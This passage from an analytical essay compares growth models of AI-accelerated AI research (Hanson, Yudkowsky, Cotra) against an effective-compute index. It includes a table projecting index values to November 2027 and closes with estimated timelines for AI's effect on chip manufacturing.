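A constant doubling time for effective compute would appear on the index as a straight line. If AI researchers shortened each doubling, the line would keep getting steeper. If rising difficulty cancelled their contribution, the line would stay straight or flatten even as AI did more of the work. Under Hanson's picture of growth, the line would bend once and then run straight at a new slope.

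Until the summer of 2026, the index fitted Hanson's pattern best because it bent in 2024 and then kept a steady pace. The bend was apparently caused by a new training method, not the arrival of AI researchers. A strict calendar trend fits poorly because the pace more than doubled within a few years. The argument from rising difficulty remains open. If Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast and progress has only doubled, most of their extra effort is going into harder problems or waiting for experiments.

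Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if AI keeps speeding up researchers as it improves and each gain adds to the next. This requires feedback strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the feedback at about 60% of that strength and expected the figure to rise. METR measured a doubling of the pace, which is consistent with either a feedback loop that is already accelerating or one that will settle at a higher speed, because both raise the pace at first.

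The next year of scores should remove some of these possibilities. The table extends the index to November 2027 under four assumptions.

| Course of progress after Claude Fable 5.2 | Index in November 2027 |
|---|---|
| The score was a lucky exception, and the old line continues | 182 |
| A single jump, then 14 points a year again | 188 |
| A steady pace of 28 points a year | 202 |
| A pace that keeps rising from 28 points a year | above 202 |

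Epoch AI's margin of error for a single new record is about five points, so a score near 202 would be easy to tell from one near 188. The third and fourth rows, which distinguish Hanson's view from Yudkowsky's, will be harder to tell apart. Doing so would require a second increase in pace, clearly later than the first, with no new training method or surge in spending to explain it.

AI's effect on chips will take longer to see. Design tools could shorten the interval between AI chips within a few years, and the evidence would be new designs reaching production sooner. A new manufacturing process usually takes five to seven years to reach full output. At that pace, if TSMC began one in 2026 with AI agents working on it from the first day, it would reach full output between 2031 and 2033.
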